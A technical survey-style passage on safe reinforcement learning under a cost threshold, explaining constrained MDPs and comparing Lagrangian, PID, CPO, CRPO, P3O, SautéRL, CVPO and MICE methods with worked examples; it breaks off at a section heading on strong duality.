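# Safe reinforcement learning under a cost threshold

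## Reward, cost and threshold

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent, such as a robot or car controller, to perform a task well while keeping harmful events within a limit. The agent learns by trial and error from a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which records unwanted events such as collisions. A designer sets a cost threshold, and the agent is trained to earn the most reward it can without exceeding it. In most of this work, the threshold applies to the average cost over many runs, so an agent can comply even if its cost is well above the threshold in a large share of them.

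### The constrained decision problem

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (a position, a speed, a set of sensor readings) and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Distant rewards then count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends.

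A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards under the policy and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected sum of discounted costs. A common cost function equals 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 on every other step, so that the undiscounted sum simply counts unsafe steps. A designer can also use several cost functions, each with its own threshold.

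*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Altman showed that if at least one policy can meet the thresholds in a problem with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the CMDP as the standard formalism for agents that must stay safe while they learn. Some other formulations limit the cost of every episode or every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven in common use, with the expected-cost constraint among the most popular.

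A threshold must be on the same scale as the sum it limits, but algorithms often train on discounted cost, while Ray and colleagues, like many after them, evaluate them on the undiscounted total per episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion for long episodes. If the designer tolerates unsafe steps at a rate $d_{\text{rate}}$, and those steps are spread evenly through the episode, the matching discounted threshold is about $d_{\text{rate}}/(1-\gamma)$. For example, a rate of one step in ten with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a threshold of about 10.

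If the limit is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, the rate is 0.025 per step and the discounted equivalent is 2.5. A programmer who compared the discounted sum with 25 instead would allow about 250 unsafe steps per episode. Even the correct conversion assumes that unsafe steps are evenly spaced. An agent whose collisions cluster late in the episode accumulates almost no discounted cost from them.

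### A worked example with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 40, or a slow route, which earns 12 at a cost of 10. The cost threshold is 25, and rewards and costs are not discounted.

Always taking the fast route exceeds the cost threshold, while always taking the slow route stays 15 units below it. The robot can instead choose at random at the fork, taking the fast route in a share $p$ of episodes. Its average cost is then $10 + 30p$ and its average reward is $12 + 8p$. The threshold allows $p$ up to one half, where the average cost is exactly 25 and the average reward is 16, compared with 12 for the slow route, the only fixed choice within the threshold.

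Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a two-state problem with the same structure to show that a single constraint is enough to make randomness worthwhile. He also cites a result from Altman's book that with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states. The robot has one constraint and randomises only at the fork. Szepesvári concedes that it is hard to persuade people in engineering to accept randomness, because they want behaviour they can reproduce and explain. If the robot had to commit to one route, its reward would fall by a quarter, from 16 to 12.

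Algorithms usually find such a policy by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Switching from the slow route to the fast one adds 8 units of reward and 30 units of cost, so the two routes score equally when $\lambda = 8/30 \approx 0.267$. The table gives this difference between reward and weighted cost at that value of $\lambda$ and at one value on either side.

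| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.267 | Score at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 20 | 40 | 12 | 9.33 | 4 |
| Always slow | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9.33 | 8 |
| Half and half | 16 | 25 | 11 | 9.33 | 6 |

Kushwaha and colleagues call the multiplier a "price", as does Bista (2026) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, and the example shows why. If the designer raised the threshold from 25 to 26, the robot could take the fast route slightly more often and its reward would rise to 16.27. One more unit of permitted cost is therefore worth 0.267 units of reward.

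However, the right multiplier alone does not determine the right policy. At 0.267, every mixture of the two routes scores 9.33, including the policy that always goes fast and always exceeds the threshold. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy". Constrained algorithms therefore keep adjusting the multiplier during training, raising it when measured cost is above the threshold and lowering it when cost is below.

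A second problem is that the half-and-half policy satisfies the constraint exactly, but only on average. No episode costs 25, and half of them cost 40, which is 60% over the threshold. This matters if the cost represents collisions with pedestrians, but not if it represents battery wear, which averages out over a week of deliveries.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

An alternative is a fixed penalty, where an ordinary agent is trained on the reward minus a constant coefficient times the cost. For the robot, no coefficient singles out the policy that the designer wanted. The table shows that the robot would always take the fast route, at a cost of 40, if the coefficient were below 0.267, and always take the slow route, at a cost of 10, if it were above 0.267.

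Ray and colleagues object, more practically, that a designer who wants "at most 25" cannot work out the matching coefficient before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

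Evidence from a related problem suggests that finding a suitable penalty coefficient can take several training runs. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe training a neural network to use at most half of its parameters. Finding a satisfactory penalty by repeated bisection took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. They also argue that constraints make decisions more accountable, because anyone can see and contest a threshold being raised from 25 to 30, while lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They limit their case to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may be the better choice for soft preferences.

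Ray and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a fixed trade-off does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning, even if it ends in safe behaviour. But stating a constraint does not enforce it during training either, so their point is weaker than it seems. Bista warns that an agent may exceed its threshold while the multiplier is still adapting.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) addresses the more theoretical question of whether a single reward can express a threshold at all. It sets out the axioms that preferences must satisfy for a single reward to represent them, and shows that constrained objectives can violate two of them. One is independence, which requires that if a person prefers A to B, mixing each equally with the same third option should not reverse the preference. The two routes can violate this axiom. With a threshold of 25, the designer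 prefers "always slow" to "always fast", because "always fast" is not allowed. If each is mixed equally with the slow route, the first option is still "always slow", with a reward of 12, but the second becomes the half-and-half policy, which is allowed and earns 16, so the designer now prefers the second.

This rules out an exact translation of the averaged threshold into a single reward. A sceptic could question the averaged threshold before giving up on the single reward, since it is odd that the fast route should become acceptable merely because other episodes are slow.

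### The reward-only reply

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) reject the separate cost signal because it requires the designer to specify a cost function as well as a reward function, which they write "can be as challenging as designing a reward function". They also object that the large thresholds in common use permit frequent violations. They instead keep a single reward and calculate how severe the penalty for an unsafe state has to be.

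The "Minmax penalty" depends on the range of ordinary rewards and two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to finish the task. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely; it is 1 in a deterministic task and shrinks towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. If ordinary rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the penalty is the lower of $R_{\min}$ and $(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,D/C$. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 10 and a controllability of 0.5, the penalty is −20. A theorem shows that if unsafe states give any reward below the penalty, every optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching them, whatever the task rewards are. Since $D$ and $C$ are hard to measure, the practical algorithm instead uses the gap between the lowest and highest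 values the agent has estimated so far.

To test the method, Nangue Tasse and colleagues altered a Safety Gym navigation task so that any collision ended the episode. They compared an ordinary learner using their learned penalty with two constrained algorithms with the threshold set to 0. Over ten training runs each, the constrained algorithms kept a fairly high failure rate, while the learned penalty cut failures sharply with some loss of return. This is good evidence for the method in tasks where one mistake ends the episode. It has little bearing on tasks whose threshold allows some cost, because the altered task allowed no collisions.

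The method also solves less of the specification problem than the argument implies. Someone still has to tell the algorithm which states are unsafe, and a list of unsafe states is a cost function with the values 0 and 1. The designer no longer has to choose the size of the penalty, but can no longer set a threshold either. An agent that minimised harm in the two-route problem would always go slow and earn 12, even if its designer would accept an average cost of 25. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their approach covers only unsafe states that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad.

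Ray and colleagues had anticipated a broader form of the complaint, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a learned cost would carry over better between tasks, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows the first suggestion and infers both the cost function and the threshold from preferences. It does this by fixing the threshold at 0 and learning a cost function that includes the real limit, with the drawback that the designer no longer states a number that others can check.

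The advantage of a separate cost signal is that it lets the designer state how much harm is acceptable, in units that someone else can measure. On balance, the critics are right that it does not make deciding what counts as harm any easier.

### Learner, enforcement rule and module

A system that solves a CMDP has up to three layers, and published names often run them together. At the bottom is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which knows nothing of thresholds. On-policy learners use only data from the current policy and discard it after each round of updates. Off-policy learners also reuse stored data from earlier policies, so they usually need less interaction with the environment. Four learners recur in this field:

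- TRPO (trust region policy optimization), on-policy, improves the policy in steps that keep it statistically close to the previous one.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), on-policy, gets a similar effect more cheaply by clipping the incentive to change action probabilities too far in one update.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), off-policy, trains two estimates of future return and uses the lower, which curbs over-optimism.
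- SAC (soft actor-critic), off-policy, adds a bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent keeps exploring.

The choice of learner can limit which policies are available to meet the constraint. TD3 learns a single action for each state, so it could not represent the half-and-half policy at the robot's fork. In tasks with continuous controls, though, an intermediate speed may serve the same purpose.

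The second layer is the rule that enforces the threshold. Ray and colleagues attached the same kind of multiplier to TRPO and PPO to get TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead builds the cost limit into a TRPO-style update, so the learner and the rule are harder to separate. Together the two layers form a base algorithm, a constrained learning method that can run on its own.

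The third layer, a representation module, is optional. A base algorithm typically contains a policy network, a network that estimates future reward, and a cost critic, which estimates how much cost will follow from a state or action. These networks normally take the raw observation as input. A representation module is a separately trained network that gives them additional information, such as an estimate of how soon the next collision is likely to occur, or replaces the observation with a processed version. The module doesn't change the reward, the cost function or the threshold, so the cleanest way to test it is to train the same base algorithm with and without it, on the same tasks and at the same threshold.

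## How the base algorithms hold cost down

Every base algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates how much reward and cost each action leads to, and updates the policy. The algorithms differ in whether they use the cost estimate to set a penalty, limit the policy update, extend the observation or rule out individual actions, and each use fails in a different way.

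### One Lagrangian update

PPO-Lagrangian, the usual baseline, begins by collecting a batch of data. *On-Policy Algorithms*, from the safe reinforcement learning software library OmniSafe, documents a benchmark in which a batch is 20,000 steps and a full run has 500 batches.

From each batch the algorithm computes two advantages for every action. The reward advantage $A_R$ is the extra reward the action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in the same state, and the cost advantage $A_C$ is the extra cost. The algorithm combines them into

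$$A = A_R - \lambda A_C ,$$

and PPO then makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 10. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the combined advantage is 1, so the agent learns to cut the corner more often.

The algorithm then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

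where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the average cost in the batch. If $\lambda = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.01$ and the batch averages a cost of 45 against a threshold of 25, the new multiplier is $0.2 + 0.01 \times 20 = 0.4$. The corner's combined advantage becomes $3 - 4 = -1$, and the next update makes it rarer. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would pay the agent for causing harm.

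Kushwaha and colleagues derive this rule from a second optimisation problem. For each fixed $\lambda$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$ any policy can reach. The slope of $g$ is $d - J_C$, measured at the best policy for that $\lambda$, so the rule moves $\lambda$ downhill on $g$. Under suitable conditions, the lowest value of $g$ equals the best reward available within the threshold. The derivation assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes again, but real training alternates small policy updates with multiplier updates.

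TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same combined advantage and multiplier rule with TRPO's policy step. Later work on language models adds the multiplier rule to GRPO, a relative of PPO. TD3-Lagrangian replaces the advantages with two critics, $Q_R$ and $Q_C$, which are trained on stored data to estimate the reward and cost that follow an action. It adjusts the policy to raise $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$ at the action the policy would choose. Updating the multiplier still requires the current policy's cost, but stored episodes come from older policies. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles this in a SAC-based method by measuring cost only on recent episodes.

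A Lagrangian method needs only a cost critic, a starting value for $\lambda$ and a learning rate. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares costs over whole training runs, attributes PPO-Lagrangian's large swings in cost to the difficulty of setting the starting value and learning rate.

### Why the multiplier lags and overshoots

The delivery robot with two routes shows how a policy can oscillate around the threshold. Its fast route costs 40, its slow route costs 10, and the two score equally at $\lambda = 0.267$. Suppose the robot fully relearns its policy after each multiplier update. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it always goes fast, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the multiplier rises to 0.35. At 0.35 it always goes slow, the multiplier falls back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost over training equals the threshold of 25, but every second policy exceeds it by 60%.

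A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this. With $\eta = 0.001$, the multiplier $\lambda$ moves by 0.015 per update, so the robot uses five violating policies in a row before $\lambda$ first passes 0.267. After that, it flips between the two routes as before.

Neural policies change gradually, which lengthens the cycle in which cost rises above the threshold and falls back below it. The multiplier rises for as long as cost is above the threshold, so it peaks just as cost comes back down. The penalty is therefore highest when the agent needs no further correction, and cost keeps falling well below the threshold. The multiplier drops during this period and reaches its lowest point as cost climbs back through the threshold.

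In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this quarter-cycle delay from control engineering. The standard multiplier rule is an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated past error and produces this delay when badly tuned. They also pointed out that convergence proofs for the standard rule require the multiplier to move more slowly than the policy. An agent may therefore pass through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

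Their remedy borrows the other two terms of a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (never below 0), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if cost fell. Each coefficient sets the strength of its term. The table shows both rules over the same three batches, starting from an accumulated excess of 20 and a previous cost of 40. The illustrative coefficients are $K_P = K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.02$.

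| Cost in batch (threshold 25) | Standard multiplier | Proportional part | Integral part | Derivative part | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.42 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.39 |

The PID multiplier peaks when cost peaks and falls as soon as cost does. The standard multiplier is still rising in the second batch, when cost is already falling.

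Stooke and colleagues explain the proportional term's effect by treating training as motion in continuous time. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ the excess cost. Under the standard rule with learning rate $\alpha$, the parameters obey the equation of an oscillator:

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0 .$$

The matrix $A$ acts as friction. The proportional term, with strength $\beta$, adds $\beta\,\nabla g \nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces friction in any direction. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost at any level, so it can act before cost reaches the threshold, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

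On a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, the standard multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. OmniSafe reports much smaller cost extremes with PID control than with PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks. PID control requires tuning three coefficients instead of one learning rate, and Stooke and colleagues left the theory of how to choose them to later work.

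### Structural Dual Adaptation: solving for the multiplier each time

Yu and colleagues drop the running adjustment and compute a new multiplier from each batch. They start from what happens if one holds the policy fixed and asks for the exact multiplier. For a policy with average cost $c$, the standard theory minimises $\lambda(d - c)$. The answer is 0 if $c$ is below $d$ and the largest allowed multiplier if $c$ is above it, with nothing in between. They replace this switch with the minimum of

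$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\bigr] + \lambda\,(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of single episodes. The squared term makes the minimum unique and lets it move continuously as costs change. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\lambda = \beta\,\bigl(c + m(\lambda) - d\bigr),$$

cut off at 0 below and at 10 above. The new quantity $m(\lambda)$ is a weighted average of episode costs, in which episodes with a high reward after the penalty count for more. If the most rewarding episodes are also the costly ones, $m$ exceeds $c$ and the penalty rises early. A simple search finds $\lambda$ to within about 0.02 in 15 steps, without a learning rate for the multiplier.

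The formula also contains a safety margin. If every episode has the same cost, $m$ equals $c$, and the multiplier becomes positive once cost passes half the threshold. With $d = 25$ and the default $\beta = 0.1$, a cost of 15 already gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and a cost of 25 gives 2.5.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker, that must run under a speed limit. The cost threshold was 25. The overshoot in the table is the amount by which cost exceeded the threshold, averaged over all updates, with updates below the threshold counted as 0.

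| Robot and method | Updates above the threshold | Average overshoot | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, Structural Dual Adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker, Structural Dual Adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

On Ant, the final rewards were almost equal (3,200 against 3,206), and the new method added about 1.5% to computing time. The new multiplier moved at least ten times as much per update (last column), which made cost steadier. This suggests that the standard multiplier changes too slowly rather than too erratically.

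The built-in margin accounts for only part of the improvement. Any method that aims for a lower cost will exceed the threshold less often, so Yu and colleagues built a variant with a fixed margin that starts to penalise at the same cost and with the same slope as the full method. On Ant, the variant exceeded the threshold in 24.8% of updates, against 6.7% for the full method. On a swimming robot, the figures were 74.1% and 27.1%.

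The case against PID control is weaker because the violation rates above don't include it. Both methods were tested on HASARD, a benchmark of 18 task settings seen through a first-person camera. Structural Dual Adaptation met the average-cost budget in all 18, while PID control met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the others. The difference in reward was sometimes large. In one setting with a budget of 50, Structural Dual Adaptation earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID control earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. The comparison used five new runs of Structural Dual Adaptation and mostly three archived runs of each of the other methods.

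### CPO: a limit on each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training near or under the threshold, not just the last one. At each update, CPO looks for the policy that most improves reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below $d$. The new policy must also stay inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy in which predictions from the old policy's data remain reasonably accurate. CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next.

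For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters, $g$ the gradient of reward and $b$ the gradient of cost. CPO solves

$$\max_x \; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^{\top} H x \le \delta .$$

CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters, and the matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. With one cost function, the solution has a closed form and points along $H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$. Here $\lambda$ again weights cost against reward, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update.

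In a simple example, a policy has two parameters and the trust region allows any step of length up to 1. Reward rises by 1 per unit increase in either parameter, and cost rises by 10 per unit increase in the second. The current cost is 20 and the threshold is 25. Without the cost condition, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), with a predicted cost of 27.1. CPO instead takes the step (0.87, 0.50), which brings the predicted cost to exactly 25 and reduces the reward gain only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.37.

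Now suppose the current cost is 40. Even a full step straight down the cost gradient only brings it to 30, so no update in the trust region meets the threshold. CPO then makes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows, here by moving (0, −1). The next update starts from 30, so it can reach 25 and take reward into account again.

CPO ends each update with a backtracking line search. Because the straight-line predictions contain errors, it checks the proposed step against estimates from the sampled data and shortens the step until those estimates satisfy both conditions. Approximation and sampling errors remain. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single idealised update can exceed the threshold.

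"Constrained Policy Optimization" shows the advantage of CPO over a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust region but adjusts a multiplier on cost during training. In one task, an ant-like robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower zone. The Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but substantially reduced its reward. CPO stayed close to the limit in both cases.

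However, in most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues had CPO constrain the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, and they scored both methods on that sum. Adding the estimate almost completely offset CPO's errors on the true cost. Without it, CPO was only "nearly" within the limit.

Later results are less favourable to CPO. OmniSafe found significant swings in its cost during training. In the OmniSafe benchmark, CPO finished above the cost threshold of 25 on all eight navigation tasks, but under it on all six speed-limit tasks. CPO needs fresh data from the current policy, and each update takes more computation than in PPO-Lagrangian. It fails when its local predictions of cost are wrong, because it lets the predicted cost reach the limit and leaves no margin for error.

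### CRPO and P3O: simpler ways to respond to a violation

CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization), from 2021, simplifies CPO but keeps its two modes. If the measured cost is at most the threshold plus a small tolerance, CRPO takes an ordinary step to increase reward; otherwise, it takes one to reduce cost. It needs a reliable cost estimate, a step size and a tolerance, but no multiplier or constrained subproblem.

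The two-route robot shows the drawback. Suppose that each step changes the share of fast trips by 0.1 and that the tolerance is 2. When half the trips are fast, the cost is 25, so CRPO takes a reward step to a share of 0.6, where the cost is 28. That exceeds the threshold plus the tolerance, 27, so CRPO takes a cost step back to 0.5. The policy then alternates between costs of 25 and 28 and averages 26.5, slightly above the threshold. Smaller steps narrow the range but slow down learning. Noise also causes errors near the limit, where a batch that overestimates the cost can trigger a cost step that undoes useful progress, and one that underestimates it can let the agent move further into violation.

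P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization), from 2022, returns to a fixed penalty but charges it only on the excess. It takes PPO-style steps to increase

$$J_R - \kappa\,\max(0,\; J_C - d),$$

using estimates of both terms from the batch. The difference from an ordinary fixed penalty is larger than it looks. As the previous section showed, no fixed price on all cost makes the two-route robot choose the half-and-half policy. With P3O's penalty, any $\kappa$ above 0.267 does. Up to a half share of fast trips there is no penalty, and going faster gains 8 units of reward per unit of share. Beyond a half, $\kappa = 0.4$ takes away 12, so the robot stops exactly at the threshold. With $\kappa = 0.2$ the penalty takes away only 6, and the robot always goes fast.

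P3O therefore needs a coefficient $\kappa$ larger than the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is unknown before training. If $\kappa$ is too small, the agent can gain more reward by exceeding the threshold than it loses to the penalty. Results in HASARD seem to show this: on one task with a cost threshold of 50, P3O's average cost was 176, 179 and 429 at the three difficulty levels. If $\kappa$ is very large, the cost term dominates the update whenever a noisy cost estimate crosses the threshold.

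OmniSafe describes P3O as conservative on four selected tasks, with slightly less reward and steadier cost than PPO-Lagrangian. In OmniSafe's full results, however, P3O finished above the cost threshold on all eight navigation tasks and earned almost no reward.

### SautéRL: the remaining budget as an input

All the methods so far constrain an average, and their policies cannot respond to what has already happened in an episode. An agent with 24 units of cost behind it acts just like one with none, if it is in the same place. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, change this by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the observation. It starts at $d$, and each step updates it to

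$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at that step. Without discounting, $z$ simply counts down from 25. The method leaves the reward unchanged while $z$ is at least 0 and replaces it with a large fixed penalty at every step afterwards. An ordinary learner such as PPO or SAC can then train on the altered task without a multiplier.

The method also applies the limit to each episode separately, so the two-route robot can no longer offset a fast trip with a slow one. If the penalty is large enough, the robot always goes slow and earns 12 instead of 16. A per-episode limit is better suited to collisions than to battery wear.

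SautéRL needs costs that are never negative, since otherwise an overspent budget could recover. It also needs a large enough penalty. Sootla and colleagues show that as the penalty grows, the altered problem approaches the ideal one, in which the penalty is infinite, but any real run uses a finite penalty. SautéRL can also produce one policy that works at many thresholds by training with randomly chosen starting budgets.

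SautéRL's typical failure comes from its reshaped reward, which gives every action the same penalty for the rest of the episode once the budget is gone, so the agent has no reason to limit further cost. An agent that overspends early in most episodes learns little about avoiding cost. This may explain why results differ so much between tasks. On the Ant speed task, PPO with SautéRL averaged a cost of 16.8 with very little variation between runs. On the HASARD task where P3O failed, SautéRL's cost at the first level was 424 against a budget of 50.

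Although SautéRL adds an input, it is not a representation module, because it also changes the reward.

### Methods that lean on the cost critic

CVPO (constrained variational policy optimization), from 2022, is an off-policy method that splits each update into two steps, following the expectation-maximisation procedure from statistics. The first step works out how the agent should act in a set of stored states, without yet changing the policy network. It samples several actions in each state and reweights them by

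$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)}{T}\right).$$

Solving a small convex problem gives the cost weight $\lambda$ and the temperature $T$, so that the predicted cost meets the threshold and the target policy $q$ stays close to the old policy. Suppose that two actions are equally likely under the old policy, that the first earns 2 more units of reward but incurs 10 more units of cost, and that $T = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the actions remain equally likely under $q$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the first action's probability falls from 50% to 12%. The second step trains the policy network to imitate $q$ by supervised learning.

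CVPO avoids the slow multiplier by solving for $\lambda$ afresh at each update, and it makes good use of stored data. However, it depends heavily on the cost critic, $Q_C$. If the critic is wrong, the first step meets the threshold only according to the critic's estimates. Yu and colleagues note that CVPO's optimality result covers the first step, while in the second a neural network has to fit the first step's solution. A poor fit can push the real policy back over the limit.

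The 2021 method Conservative Safety Critics trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure and uses it to filter the agent's actions. Before each move, the agent draws an action from its policy and draws another if the critic's estimate is above a set level. If it finds no acceptable action, it can fall back on the drawn action with the lowest estimate.

The filter can block a harmful action before the agent takes it, which no adjustment between batches can do. But the critic learns from examples of failure, so protection is weakest at the start of training. If the overestimation is too strong, the filter rejects nearly every action and the agent stops exploring, while if it is too weak, dangerous actions in unfamiliar states get through. The filter also judges single actions, so a designer who wants an average cost of at most 25 per episode has to find the matching filter threshold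 by trial and error.

### MICE: correcting underestimated costs

The conservative critic's bias towards high estimates is useful because ordinary cost critics tend to estimate too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 20, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 15 or 25. The estimates are right on average, but if the agent prefers the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 15 three times out of four and 25 otherwise, an average of 17.5. The agent therefore favours actions whose costs are underestimated, and the critic then learns from these low estimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same mechanism makes rewards look too high, which is why TD3 uses the lower of two estimates.

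In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' predictions in CPO and PID Lagrangian with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. They found consistent and significant underestimation in several environments. This would explain violations that better multiplier control cannot remove, since the policy update relies on a cost estimate that is too low.

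Their method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. When the agent enters a new state, MICE compresses its description and compares it with the ten most similar states in memory. The closer the match, the higher the extra cost $c^I$, which MICE adds to the critic's training target:

$$c + \beta\, c^I + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a').$$

The critic learns higher cost values near unsafe states the agent has already visited. To avoid overestimating costs, MICE compares the critic's estimates with costs along sampled episodes, then raises $\beta$ if the estimates are too low and reduces it if they are too high. A further factor shrinks $\beta$ towards zero over training, and the proof that the critic converges to the correct values depends on this decay. The protection against underestimation is therefore temporary, and helps most if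 underestimation occurs mainly early in training.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and PID Lagrangian and tested it on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost threshold of 25 and six seeds per method. MICE exceeded the threshold less than the original algorithms did, with similar or better reward, and on the speed-limit tasks it stayed within the threshold throughout training. The paper reports the results as learning curves without violation rates, so the gain is hard to compare with the figures for Structural Dual Adaptation.

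Two further experiments support their explanation. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Inflating the cost everywhere is therefore not enough. They also reversed TD3's remedy by using the higher of two cost estimates, which reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

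When adapting an off-policy learner, it is easy to pick the wrong one of two cost estimates. Yu and colleagues' SAC-based method takes the lower estimate for cost as well as for reward, although a lower cost estimate is less cautious. The method still met the threshold on all five speed-limit tasks, while the standard SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on three, so a responsive multiplier may partly compensate for an optimistic critic.

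MICE needs extra computation to search its memory, and it can only flag states that resemble earlier violations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe examples are prohibitively expensive to collect in fields such as autonomous driving. They suggest filling the memory from existing datasets instead and correcting for the difference between the recorded behaviour and the agent's own.

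## What the theorems guarantee

Theorems support both the adjustable Lagrange multiplier and CPO's limit on each update, and others bound the cost an agent accumulates while it learns. However, these results depend on assumptions that neural networks rarely meet, and they concern expected cost, not the cost of any one episode.

### Strong duality and Slater's condition

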